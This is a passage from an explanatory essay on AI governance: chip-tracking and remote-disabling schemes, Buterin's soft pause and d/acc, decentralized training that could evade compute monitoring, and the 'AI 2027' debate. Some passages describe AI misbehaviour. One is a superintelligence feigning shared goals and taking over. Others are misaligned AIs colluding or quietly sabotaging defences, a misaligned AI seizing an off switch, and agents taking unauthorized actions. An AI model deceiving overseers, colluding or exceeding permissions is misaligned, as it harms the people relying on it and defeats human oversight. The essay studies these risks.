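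Tracking a chip's location doesn't by itself let anyone turn it off, but a manufacturer could add a mechanism that disables the chip if it can't prove that it is in an approved country. A system first built to catch smugglers would then give its operator power over every customer abroad.

On-chip limits would do this more directly. In one design that Ansari describes, a manufacturer would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Every computation would use up part of an allowance, and the chip would fail when the allowance reached zero unless a regulator had renewed its licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. In a milder design, a chip whose licence expired would keep running at 1% of its normal speed.

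Ansari rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to working. Physical inspection is ready now and timed location checks are close, but on-chip meters and off switches still need research. Leading chip firms might take between 18 months and four years to develop them, and replacing enough of the old chips would take another four years. Even if the work started today, enough new chips would not be in place until some time between 2032 and 2034.

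Whoever controlled licence renewals would have great power. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or even a misaligned AI might seize an off switch, and that officials might abuse it. A foreign government would have to accept that someone in Washington could shut down its data centres, which is why Ansari thinks the objections to remote disabling are mainly political.

### Buterin's soft pause

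Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, tried to design an off switch without this problem. He says he would prefer to start with legal liability for harm, but if he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would support the ability to impose a "soft" pause. The pause would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, leaving some compute running while people had time to prepare.

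Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same three signatures would work for every such chip in the world, because they would not be specific to any one chip. If any body withheld its signature, all the chips would stop.

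Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop everyone's chips, but even all three together could not stop a rival's chips while keeping a friend's running. Buterin's main complaint about export controls is that they allow this kind of favouritism. He also thinks a superintelligence disaster is most likely to come from a military, and that governments exempt their own militaries from safety laws. Such exemptions are much harder to make under a rule that stops all chips or none.

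Requiring all three signatures would catch more real dangers but also cause more wrongful stops, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the bodies judge independently and each would miss a real danger 30% of the time. All three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3^3). But if each would wrongly refuse to sign 5% of the time, at least one would do so, and stop the chips, 14% of the time (1 − 0.95^3). If two signatures were enough to keep the chips running, wrongful stops would fall to 0.7%, but the bodies would fail to stop 22% of real dangers.

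The 5% has to apply to a whole scare, not to each weekly signature, because a 14% chance every week would stop the world's AI about once every seven weeks. It is also optimistic to assume that the three bodies would make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same safety reports from the same companies, they might make the same mistakes, and in the extreme case three signatures would be no better than one.

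The same chips that train new models also run existing ones, so a wrongful stop would shut down most AI services along with the training. Nobody could restart the chips until all three bodies signed again, so a government that captured one of the bodies could demand concessions from everybody else. Sastry and colleagues had noticed, in an earlier form of the idea, that spreading control among several parties stops any one of them from going ahead alone but also gives great power to everyone with a veto.

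A stop would also affect some countries more than others. It would help any country that had a large stock of chips without the component, or that could secretly make them. A country that was behind in the race might also press one of the bodies to refuse, since it would have less to lose from a stop. Buterin suggests random inspections to find chips that break the rule, so his scheme needs inspectors as well as cryptography. It would be much fairer than a switch controlled by one government, but only if the makers of nearly all advanced chips took part.

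Nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control, and Ansari calls it speculative. One unsolved problem is what should happen if a signatory doesn't respond. Under Buterin's rule, a week-long computer failure at one of the bodies would have the same effect as a refusal.

The scheme would also have to start long before the emergency. Older chips would keep running without signatures, although they would matter less as total compute capacity grew. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts that growth at 2.6 times a year. If it continued, and every new chip had the component, older chips would fall to a tenth of the total after about two and a half years and to a hundredth after about five. Development would take years as well, so the soft pause might not be ready until the 2030s.

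### How fast an outsider could catch up

Better algorithms weaken any limit on chips because they let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed halves every eight months. If the leader pauses, an outsider with 10% as much compute catches up when the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. An outsider with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. A two-year pause would therefore end about three months before the outsider with 10% caught up.

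It is unclear how well the eight-month rate describes 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. If the whole difference came from more efficient models, the compute needed for a given amount of agent work would be halving about every 15 months. At that rate, the outsiders would need about four and eight years, respectively. But this estimate is for running AI, and training efficiency may improve at quite a different pace.

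The gap between open and closed models provides a rough check on the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If both rates hold, a developer who always has a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 11 months behind. The best open-weight models are about three to ten months behind, depending on the test. Their makers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, or may learn from the leaders' published methods and outputs. Still, the comparison does not suggest that the compute needed halves more slowly than every eight months.

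The calculation also assumes that the outsider never gets more chips. If its compute grew by a factor of 2.6 each year while the requirement halved every eight months, it would catch up in about 14 months starting from 10%, or 28 months starting from 1%. Smuggling or a domestic chip industry would make a pause much shorter.

A worldwide cut in compute would have the opposite effect, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If the soft pause halved the rate of algorithmic progress, an outsider with 10% of the leader's compute and no new chips would need 53 months instead of 27. This is an advantage of Buterin's plan over a pause by one company or country, which would not slow anyone else's research. But automated AI research could shorten the time again, especially if it found improvements that need few experiments.

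Under any of these assumptions, chip control could delay AI development by a year or two, but it probably couldn't hold back a determined government for a decade. It is therefore more useful to people who know what they would do with the extra time than to those who want superintelligence never to exist.

### Training without one big data centre

Chip control also depends on finding the chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that make this harder. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many people contribute machines, ideally with nobody in charge.

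Both use the same technique. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies then exchange what they have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections because the copies had to synchronise constantly. Newer algorithms can reduce communication by a factor of about 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

Distributed training by a large company should remain fairly easy for inspectors to detect, because each site would still be very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need over 800 megawatts on average, more than twice the power of the data centre that xAI had built in Memphis.

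Decentralized training is harder to detect, but it happens at a much smaller scale. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have each trained models of about 10 billion parameters using GPUs on different continents. Prime Intellect's machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes while training INTELLECT-1. The resulting models performed worse than others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues note that these projects mainly aimed to show that such training could work.

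Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized runs are growing about 20-fold a year and could technically reach frontier scale, but concludes that their developers are unlikely to gather that much compute this decade. The main obstacle is getting enough people to contribute enough good chips. Volunteers have contributed GPUs on a large scale before, with 280,000 at the peak of Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. But AI training makes very different demands on hardware, so that number is a poor guide to how large a model those machines could have trained.

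A long pause would make decentralized networks more important. Suppose the largest network has a thousandth of the compute behind a frontier model. If the network grows 20-fold a year and the frontier grows fourfold, the network needs more than four years to catch up. If the frontier stops, it needs about two years and four months, even without better algorithms. Maintaining 20-fold growth for that long would be very difficult, but a ban on large data centres would give people a new reason to join.

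The soft pause would leave between 1 and 10% of the world's compute running, much of it in consumer hardware. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that 10% was probably at least 1.2 million H100s, as much as Anthropic was using. Nobody could combine all of this today. But if decentralized training became efficient enough to do so, a 90% cut would leave enough compute for a frontier project that nobody could switch off.

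For some people in the participatory camp, that would be a success. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the same properties of compute as Sastry and colleagues, but treats the concentration of compute as a bottleneck that its training protocol "attacks". The hope is that networks of smaller actors could then train capable models themselves. Kryś and colleagues also think collectively owned models could benefit people by keeping them from depending on a few companies. But they worry that a network without a centre has nobody a regulator could order to stop.

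No network had achieved full decentralization when they wrote. They also point out that the new algorithms change where compute can be located, but not how much of it a model needs. Large companies can adopt any improvement the startups find and apply it to far more chips. Chip control therefore still works reasonably well against anyone who needs to match the frontier, but less well against someone who only needs to reach a fixed level of ability. How much that matters depends on whether that level is dangerous.

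### Would enforcement keep spreading?

The most serious objection to chip control is that the compute limits would have to keep falling and monitoring would have to expand as they did. If the compute required for a given ability halves every eight months, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after about four and a half years to keep capping the same ability. The small clusters that its draft treaty leaves unmonitored could easily reach that level. After about six and a half years the limit would be 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 running at half speed could reach in a little over three weeks.

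An agency that began by inspecting a few hundred large buildings would end up looking for individual machines worth about $30,000 each. It could hardly find them without searching private property or monitoring what people compute. This would be far less intrusive than the "freedom tags" in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, but far more intrusive than the modest regime that supporters of compute governance usually describe.

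Since 2022, US controls have expanded to cover who uses a chip remotely as well as where it goes. Johnson reports that the November rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. So far these checks apply to companies buying large amounts of compute, not to ordinary users, and they resemble the checks banks must make on who owns a business account. Still, the rule shows that closing one loophole can require information about more people.

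Buterin expects the weekly signature to prevent this sort of spread, because people would find it too annoying on their own devices. That seems doubtful, since most laptops and phones go online every day and could collect the signature without their owners noticing. A law that exempted consumer hardware would be a better safeguard, though a later government could repeal it.

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing. They call compute governance a double-edged sword that governments could use to "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes", and they want legal safeguards, regular reviews and privacy-protecting technology. But if small machines stay exempt while dangerous abilities need less and less compute, the controls will eventually stop working. Anyone who proposes them has to decide in advance whether to let them lapse or keep extending them. Someone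 who thinks one runaway system could kill everyone will find it hard to let them lapse, so critics of centralization have good reason to worry that the controls will keep expanding.

Sastry and colleagues suggest letting the largest and best-regulated developers, who would still have the most capable systems, use them to protect society from whatever other people build on uncontrolled chips. This works only if defence can keep up with attack. Buterin agrees that chip limits are temporary and estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. That may be too pessimistic, because if the compute needed halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of only about 180 in that time. He concludes that a pause is worth having only if people use it to build something more lasting, which for him means better defences against hacking, pandemics and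 manipulation.

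## Defensive acceleration: Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Buterin described those defences before he proposed the soft pause. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that people should speed up technologies that protect them, especially ones that work without a powerful central authority, and be more careful with the rest. He called this programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Differential development means favouring safer technologies over more dangerous ones, an idea Buterin traces to effective altruist writing. So d/acc, one of the participatory camp's main programmes, comes partly from the movement that produced much of the safety camp.

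He also shares much of that camp's diagnosis. He thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, and that a superintelligence that turned against people might leave no survivors. But he worries a great deal about human rulers too. Even the worst dictators have lacked the attention to watch everybody. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that a political elite of the same size could use AI to control a whole country.

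### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into four kinds. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as the Starlink satellites that helped Ukraine stay online after the Russian invasion. Biological defence includes air filters, which slow the spread of airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet.

Cyber defence deals with people whom everyone would recognise as attackers, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet. One of Buterin's favourite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Someone could use one to prove to a website that they hold a valid passport from a particular country without revealing who they are. The site could then keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

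Information defence is for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's main example is Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts. It displays the notes that users across the political spectrum approve, so one side can't push through its own corrections by outnumbering the other.

Buterin admits that some technologies don't fit neatly into his division between offensive and defensive technologies. Nuclear technology, for example, includes weapons that favour attack and power generation that doesn't. He replies that "freedom" also has unclear cases and is still a useful idea. That reply is fair for air filters, but a general-purpose AI model is almost entirely an unclear case, because the same skill that finds a security hole for a system's owner also finds it for an attacker.

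### Freedom and easy defence

Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Mountains protected Switzerland and the self-governing peoples of Zomia, in the highlands of Southeast Asia. He contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe, which he calls the opposite of a utopia of good government. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

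Buterin found a smaller example in Gitcoin, a platform where small donors help decide which projects share a pool of money. When some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other users thought harmful, he suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many users hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support, which is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board. Good defences reduce the number of such decisions. If a vaccine arrives quickly, for instance, there is less reason to force people to stay at home.

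The Gitcoin argument is more convincing than the one about mountains, because mountains protect whoever lives behind them, including the North Korean government. Medieval castles made defence easy for the lords who owned them, and Buterin says explicitly that he doesn't want that kind of defence. His claim therefore needs the condition that ordinary people control the defences. An effective missile shield around a dictatorship would meet the "defensive" part of d/acc while making the dictator harder to remove.

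In *d/acc*, Buterin explains why he wants all three parts of the programme. Without the defensive part, he argues, decentralized AI might prevent a dictatorship for a while, but people would live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then ruling permanently. It also would not stop AIs from displacing humans altogether.

Buterin argues that if defensive acceleration isn't decentralized, the central authority can itself be the source of danger. He gives Covid as an example: research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive rules provoked a backlash.

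Buterin argues that without "acceleration", people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly keeps developing gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons, but not forever. Many supporters of a halt would agree that it can't last forever, and ask only that it last long enough to serve its purpose.

### Whom to trust with the first superintelligence

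Buterin's fear of centralised power also leads him to oppose pivotal acts and MAGIC, the proposed single laboratory. He expects an organisation that built the only superintelligence to become a minimal world government, whatever its founders intended. His main practical objection is that people don't trust any specific institution with so much power, and he cites his polls on delay and monopoly. He adds that such a plan might make permanent totalitarianism more likely, even if it reduced the risk of extinction.

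Distrust is a serious obstacle to founding MAGIC, but it is weak evidence about how MAGIC would behave. Buterin's more direct evidence was the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman that same month. A few directors made a huge decision based on secret information and gave almost no reasons, and most of the staff sided with Altman. The board existed to put safety before profit, and it failed this small test of whether a few well-meaning people can use such power well.

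Buterin asked whether it might be more popular to ban extremely advanced AI and require all permitted models to be open source. This would match the position Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI now hold on who builds superintelligence, but it would differ on access, since everyone could download any model that remained legal.

In November 2026 he made a similar objection to a plan for AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that employees who think their lab is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open the option of a "Plan C", in which the more responsible labs race ahead, use their lead to make AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that Plan C is functionally the same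 as openly nationalist plans to win the race.

According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin argued that if several labs tried Plan C, each would see the others' decisions as dangerous and an arms race would follow. Andrew Critch had made much the same argument about labs that plan pivotal acts. Buterin also doubted that people outside the winning company's country would have any enforceable claim to a share of the gains.

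Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, criticises Alexander at length but notes that he still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Alexander wants Plan C available if that fails, not because he prefers racing to halting. Still, Buterin is right that a rival lab would see the same behaviour either way and would have to respond to it.

### Why many AIs might not stay in balance

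People who reject a single project often favour what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many companies and individuals would develop many AIs so that none became far more powerful than the others. This balance would last even after they all became superintelligent. Ramez Naam's Plural future relies on something like this.

Buterin finds the idea attractive but suspects that such a balance is unstable, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Thousands of computers run that network, and their owners can choose among several programs, known as clients, that do the same job. If most of them use one client, a single bug can endanger the whole network. A client called Prysm once had a share of more than 70%. Its share fell below 45%, but people in the community had to work to bring it down because the market did not do so automatically.

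AI would probably be harder to keep in balance than Ethereum. Ethereum's users all lose if the network fails, and they can switch to another free client fairly easily. A leading AI company profits from its dominance and has no reason to send customers to a competitor. Governments could break up or regulate the leading company, which nobody could do for Ethereum, but they would have to act while they still could.

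In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained how the leading AI developer could pull further ahead of its rivals. The ratio between the strongest AI and the second strongest stays constant if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, but it increases if growth is faster than exponential. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as one developer alone having an algorithm that makes computing power 100 times as valuable. That developer could use it to find the next improvements before anybody else.

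A simple equation shows how a small lead can grow. Suppose an AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own capability, so that *dA/dt = kA²*. Starting from *A₀*, its capability at time *t* is *A₀/(1 − kA₀t)*. If the leader starts at 1 and its rival at 0.9, the leader is at first 1.1 times as capable. That ratio rises to 2.1 by the time the leader has grown tenfold, and to 12 by the time it has grown a hundredfold. No real AI would follow this equation for long, because it reaches infinity in a finite time, but the second-strongest AI could become useless as a check before then.

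Buterin also worries that polytheistic AI might leave humans as the superintelligences' pets, even if the balance between them were stable. When he asked people to name a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, they most often chose the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. He describes the humans in it as comfortable and free, but says the machines make nearly all the important decisions.

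### AI as an extension of people

Buterin's alternative is to build AI as a tool that stays closely tied to a person. He contrasts drawing software in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft with software in which the user types a request and the AI does everything else. He also cites the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI's work into separate parts, such as planning and carrying out plans, with human feedback between them.

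Buterin expects these tools to become too slow eventually, because somebody will build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people unless a world government can stop even small groups working on laptops. He would then move on to brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and later perhaps to minds that run on computers. Because a person would take part in each decision, the combined system would have fewer chances to do something no human wanted. The plan also gives AI developers something to build, whereas he thinks the safety movement mostly tells them to stop.

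Faster interfaces remove only part of the delay. If a person spends one minute of a ten-minute job on judgment and a machine does the rest, making the machine a thousand times faster still leaves a job of about a minute. An AI that also made the judgments at that speed would finish in 0.6 seconds. Buterin says that in any competition, civilizations that give humans a lesser role will outperform those that insist on human control. His plan therefore works only if human thought itself speeds up, which seems much further away than fast AI, or if someone restrains the developers of fully independent AI.

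Developers have not followed the first step of his plan, which was to build tools instead of highly autonomous agents. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 because agents had taken unauthorized actions.

### If there are only a few years

Buterin found the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay came from the safety camp, which argued that the world could build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but not if AGI is perhaps three years away and superintelligence another three after that. Someone would therefore also have to slow down the dangerous technology, even if powerful people objected. Buterin admitted that he had proposed no specific way to do that.

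Buterin's first proposal, before the soft pause, was legal liability. People could sue someone who used an AI to cause damage, the company that offered it as a service, and perhaps its developer. He especially likes the less familiar idea of holding owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment while doing catastrophic harm. A company with a badly protected laboratory or data centre would then have a financial reason to secure it before any attack.

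Buterin prefers this to rules based on training cost because such rules go out of date. California's SB 1047, a bill he had defended against the charge that it threatened open source, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million.

Liability would probably improve ordinary security, but it is much weaker against the worst outcomes. Nobody could sue after human extinction. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its value or a thousand times. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't reach militaries, which are his main worry.

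### Could humans defend themselves in "AI 2027"?

The most detailed argument about d/acc concerns "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that only pretends to share human goals. A successor, Consensus-1, takes control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, activates them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

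Buterin replied to the AI 2027 scenario in July 2025, and Kokotajlo republished the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Buterin expected superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepted the scenario's dates for the sake of argument. He objected that the strongest AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

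For a biological attack, Buterin estimated that better air could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects around 15 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would reduce that number to about 0.8 and outbreaks would die out.

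Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 requires nearly everyone to have all three defences. If each defence covers half of the cases it could affect, independently of the others, transmission falls by a factor of 2.9, and each measles case still infects about five people. At 90% coverage, each case infects about 1.4 people, so the disease keeps spreading. Half coverage would almost stop a disease as infectious as the first strain of Covid, in which each case infected about three people. The defences would therefore be valuable against natural pandemics at much lower coverage than they would need to stop the most dangerous engineered ones.

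Buterin doesn't promise that defenders would win outright, but he thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. He also expects continuous genetic sequencing of environmental samples to reveal a silent pathogen before it has spread worldwide.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. He argues that if only an attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find many holes at first, so it matters who gets such tools early. But if everyone has one, programmers can find the holes before they release their software, or prove mathematically that the important parts have none. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates, but the chart is weak evidence, since it comes from a survey by an AI research tool. His better example, from a 2023 essay, is that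 most of the hundreds of billions of dollars held in cryptocurrency had not been stolen in over a decade, although anyone who could break into the wallets could take the money anonymously.

The attackers in that example were human, but by October 2026 Buterin was warning that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private messages (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). This is a particular problem for d/acc because many of its tools rely on cryptography. A proof that a program correctly follows an encryption method doesn't protect anyone if an AI breaks the method.

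To protect people from manipulation, Buterin wants them to have AI on their own devices that acts in their interest and warns them when someone is trying to manipulate them. A superhuman persuader would then have to persuade a person helped by an AI only slightly less capable than itself. If events move as fast as in the scenario, he thinks it might be enough to give this AI to politicians, civil servants and a few others who make the key decisions.

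### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He thought real events would be messier than the scenario, shared the worry about a single dominant AI, and agreed that hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin is right. But he denied that a trustworthy second-strongest AI would exist. In his picture, the leading company has bought, merged with or crushed its competitors by 2028, and both its AI and the Chinese one are misaligned, which leaves no trustworthy AI able to build the defences.

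He would feel more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the period of fastest progress, and if at least one had an AI that was really on humanity's side. He expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, so the company with the safe AI would fall behind. In late 2026 the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, which roughly meets his first condition. However, if AI research sped up tenfold, a three-month gap would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

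Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who doubted the case for a single Western project, partly agreed with Buterin. He thought a defender six months behind might still be in time, because filters, factories and robot armies take years to put in place. He also saw the argument as a reason not to merge the AI projects, since the world would be safer if even one of several labs solved alignment.

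Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might all have the same flaw. He also thought a coalition of misaligned AIs could quietly supply poor versions of any defence that threatened its plans. Davidson suggested that a company could test for this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and getting a separate list from human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what such an omission means. An AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that mattered.

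Several misaligned AIs might also cooperate. Lukas Finnveden, who has worked with Davidson on AI-enabled coups, expected them to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to humans for a reward. He argued that people can offer contracts backed by courts, while AIs planning to break every law have little reason to trust one another's promises. Finnveden agreed that people should try to make such deals, but he thought it less than 50% likely that they would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would probably become good at making deals, while humans might well not.

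These replies weaken Buterin's case most where one system is far ahead or all the systems share a flaw. His defences could still help against a criminal with a stolen model, or against one rogue AI among several sound ones. Containment in the five-developer model therefore seems to depend less on the number of developers than on the gap in capability between them and how differently they train their systems.

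Kokotajlo also disputed how much protection defensive technology can provide. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves, because a central force of wolf-hunters could be captured or turned against the public. Kokotajlo pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can live in body armour. He added that even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still face an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies. He would rather have countries regulate AGI jointly, which he thinks could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

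Yudkowsky, who had not read the reply, objected on historical grounds. If defensive AI could be trusted to stay ahead, he asked, where was the AI that could talk users out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why had nobody built it beforehand? His examples show that defences often arrive late, but not that they must. They count against relying on the market to provide defences, but Buterin doesn't rely on it.

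Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing who builds each defence and when. The request is reasonable because Buterin showed in his reply that many of the defences are possible, but not that anyone would install them by 2030.

The two men still agreed on some policies. Buterin wrote that slowing down superintelligence is good, and that it would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and safer still in thirty. He wrote that a treaty on the most advanced hardware might be the least intrusive way to slow it down. He also opposed the idea that American labs must race to beat China.

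### The difference from e/acc

Outsiders sometimes confuse d/acc with e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin added a little to the confusion by calling d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. He agrees with e/acc supporters that regulators approve drugs too slowly and that delays can cause many deaths. But he is uneasy about their enthusiasm for military technology, because they seem to him to assume that the strongest country will always be on the right side.

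Buterin debated e/acc's best-known advocate, Guillaume Verdon, who founded Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos. The venture capital firm a16z posted the debate on 9 April 2026, after it had aired on a sister podcast from a16z crypto. In a16z crypto's description, e/acc pushes progress forward as quickly as possible, while d/acc accelerates more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

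Buterin said that AGI in eight years would be safer than AGI in four, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, though he questioned whether humanity could choose the slower path. At the death rate Joe Carlsmith uses in his calculation about pauses, about 3% of the world's population would die in four years, while everyone alive today would die before a 400-year delay ended. So Buterin accepts real harm from delay in exchange for safety, and he disagrees with supporters of a long halt partly over how much delay is justified.

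d/acc differs most clearly from e/acc in having a category of technology that people should hold back. Publishing a more powerful model for everyone decentralizes and accelerates AI but does not necessarily defend anybody. Buterin complains that many enthusiasts for decentralized AI pay too little attention to this, and in his reply to "AI 2027" he denies that speeding up frontier AI is good just because it happens in the open.

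### What people have built

Much of the work Buterin presents as d/acc started before he coined the name. Two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi, began with a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid emergency and later built up medical research in India. Balvi has funded vaccine projects, cheap molecular tests, masks, research on Long Covid, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Balvi requires its projects to be open source.

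On the digital side, the Zupass app uses zero-knowledge proofs to let someone prove that they have a ticket without giving their name. Hundreds of people used it at a two-month gathering in Montenegro in 2023, and thousands later used it for conference tickets. In November 2024 an Ethereum conference included a one-day summit on d/acc, with sessions on subjects from biological defence to decentralized AI. The summit ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024).

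By January 2025, Buterin was reporting progress on open-source vaccines, wider recognition of the value of clean indoor air, and governments using zero-knowledge proofs in identity systems. Most figures in his essays are user counts, which show that a tool works and that people want it. But ticket buyers at a technology conference are unusually willing to try new cryptography, and the number of people using Zupass doesn't show whether such tools would withstand a superhuman attacker. A trial comparing infections in buildings with and without improved air would come much closer to testing d/acc's claims.

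Buterin acknowledges that funding is another weakness. Open-source defences benefit everyone, including people who never paid for them, and a programme that avoids central control gives up many of the usual ways to make a profit. In most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, the leading projects were still proprietary in early 2025.

Buterin has tried to improve how donors divide money among projects through a method called deep funding. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. Anyone can submit an AI model that predicts the answers for all the other pairs, and the final allocation uses the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. The method could direct money to obscure software that important programs rely on, but donors must fund the pool first.

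## Plurality and public input into AI

Another part of the participatory camp starts with the question of who decides what AI should do, which better defences don't settle. Its best-known members are Audrey Tang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Glen Weyl, an economist who had earlier argued with Scott Alexander about rule by experts. They want the people who live with AI to help set its aims, and some also think the industry is building the wrong thing.

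### The objection to AI that replaces people

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes the second complaint at length. Its seven contributors include Weyl, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan. They criticize a vision they found in the stated goals of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, in which machines match and then surpass people, and work without them.

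They argue that this vision inherently concentrates power. A lab that wants to show off an autonomous machine has reason to spend as much as it can on the machine and involve as few people as possible. In a single year, they write, Microsoft invested $1 billion in GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per employee, which they say is about equal to Soviet investment in 1975 per employee of the state planning agency.

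Their economic objection is that building machines that imitate people is a poor way to make people richer. Between 1947 and 1987, technology in the United States created new kinds of work about as fast as it automated old ones. Since then automation has outpaced the creation of new work, and they cite an estimate that it explains 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. They think the least useful machine is one that is about as good as a worker. Suppose someone earns $100 a day and could earn only $80 elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $95 saves the employer $5 and costs the worker $20, while one that does it for $10 saves the employer $90 and costs the worker the same $20. A lab that aims for human parity is therefore aiming for the point where automation does the most harm relative to its gains. This matters less if AI passes quickly through parity, because the savings then become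 large and the dispute is about who receives them.

Siddarth and colleagues also think that the pursuit of autonomous AI rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, which they regard as collective. Anatomically modern humans improved their tools very slowly until they had institutions for sharing and preserving what they learned. An autonomous system is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once a system optimizes for it. For instance, social media companies that maximized engagement ended up promoting outrage.

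Siddarth and colleagues share this fear with the safety camp, and they cite Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues making paperclips at everyone's expense. But they conclude that people should build limited systems tied closely to human institutions, whereas most alignment researchers try to make autonomous systems safe.

They call their alternative "digital plurality" and describe it as "an ecology rather than an eschatology". They argue that technology should complement people instead of replacing them, let them take part in choosing its goals, and develop along many paths that draw on one another. Their examples include the personal computer, Wikipedia, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a task at which computers were already better than people. They want companies to credit and pay the communities whose data trains a model, give those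 communities a say in its design, and publish each technology's effect on the distribution of power.

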